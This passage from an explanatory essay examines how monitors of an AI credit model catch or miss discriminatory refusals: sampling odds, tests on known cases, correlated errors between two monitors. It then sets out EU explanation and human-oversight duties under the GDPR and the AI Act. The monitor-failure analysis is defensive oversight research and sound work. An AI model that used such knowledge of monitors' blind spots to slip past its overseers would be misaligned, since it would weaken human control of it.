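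One way to limit this problem is to use the monitor only as an alarm and judge it by its record. Suppose the bank's model refuses 10,000 applications, and 100 of those refusals depend on the postcode flag. If the monitor catches 80% of these and correctly clears 90% of the others, it flags 80 postcode refusals and 990 others, so the officer has 1,070 applications to review instead of 10,000.

Checking the rest is harder. The monitor has cleared 8,930 refusals, 20 of which depend on the flag. If the officer checks a random sample of 300, there is about a 50% chance that it contains none of the 20, so finding none would be weak evidence that the monitor had missed nothing.

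The bank can learn more by testing the monitor on cases with known answers. It could rerun old applications without the flag, collect 200 refusals that become approvals, and give the monitor the originals. A monitor that misses 20% of such cases will miss about 40 of them, enough for the bank to notice. But this tests the monitor only on a problem the bank already knows about.

A second monitor could check the first. If each misses 20% of the postcode refusals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if they have learned from similar data, they may miss the same cases, and the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed. Agreement between monitors is reassuring only if we have reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

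The most useful summaries would contain claims that people can check. If the monitor reports that "the model will approve this application if the postcode flag is removed", the officer can test that by running the model again, but they would have to take "this refusal looks discriminatory" on trust. As with the highlighted route through the maze, the monitor does the searching and a person can quickly check what it found.

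A monitor's report that it found no problems is much harder to check than a report of a specific problem, just as it is harder to show that a maze has no route through it than to check a given route. Monitors therefore seem better suited to finding problems than to certifying that a model has none. This fits with Anthropic's decision not to treat its activation-reading tools as a primary line of defense.

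### What European law requires

European law requires explanations to be both faithful and interpretable when an automated decision affects someone. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The court enforcing this finding then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose.

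According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, a company that automates credit assessments must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Giving the customer the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

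The bank's list of 40,000 weights would fail this standard because applicants couldn't understand it. The explanation "Your debt is too high" would fail because it doesn't describe what the network did. A letter would come much closer if it said that the bank used the applicant's income, debt and postcode, and would have approved the application without the postcode flag.

The applicant still can't tell whether a clear letter is true, because only the bank can run its network. The ruling offers some help, because a company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

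Two articles of the EU's AI Act add further duties. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers decisions made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could cover the bank even if a loan officer makes the final decision. To be clear, an explanation must be one people can understand, and it's hard to see how a false account of the system's role could be meaningful.

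Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, this includes enabling overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much, override it, and stop the system.

The current dates come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to National Law Review, it entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The postponed duties include those in Article 14. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

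It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter that *Article 113* postpones, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

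When Article 14 does apply, a company should not assume that it has complied just because it added an explanation to the overseer's screen. Jabbour's clinicians were shown explanations and still followed the biased model. To find out whether people can oversee a system, the company should give them cases it knows the system gets wrong and count how many they correct.
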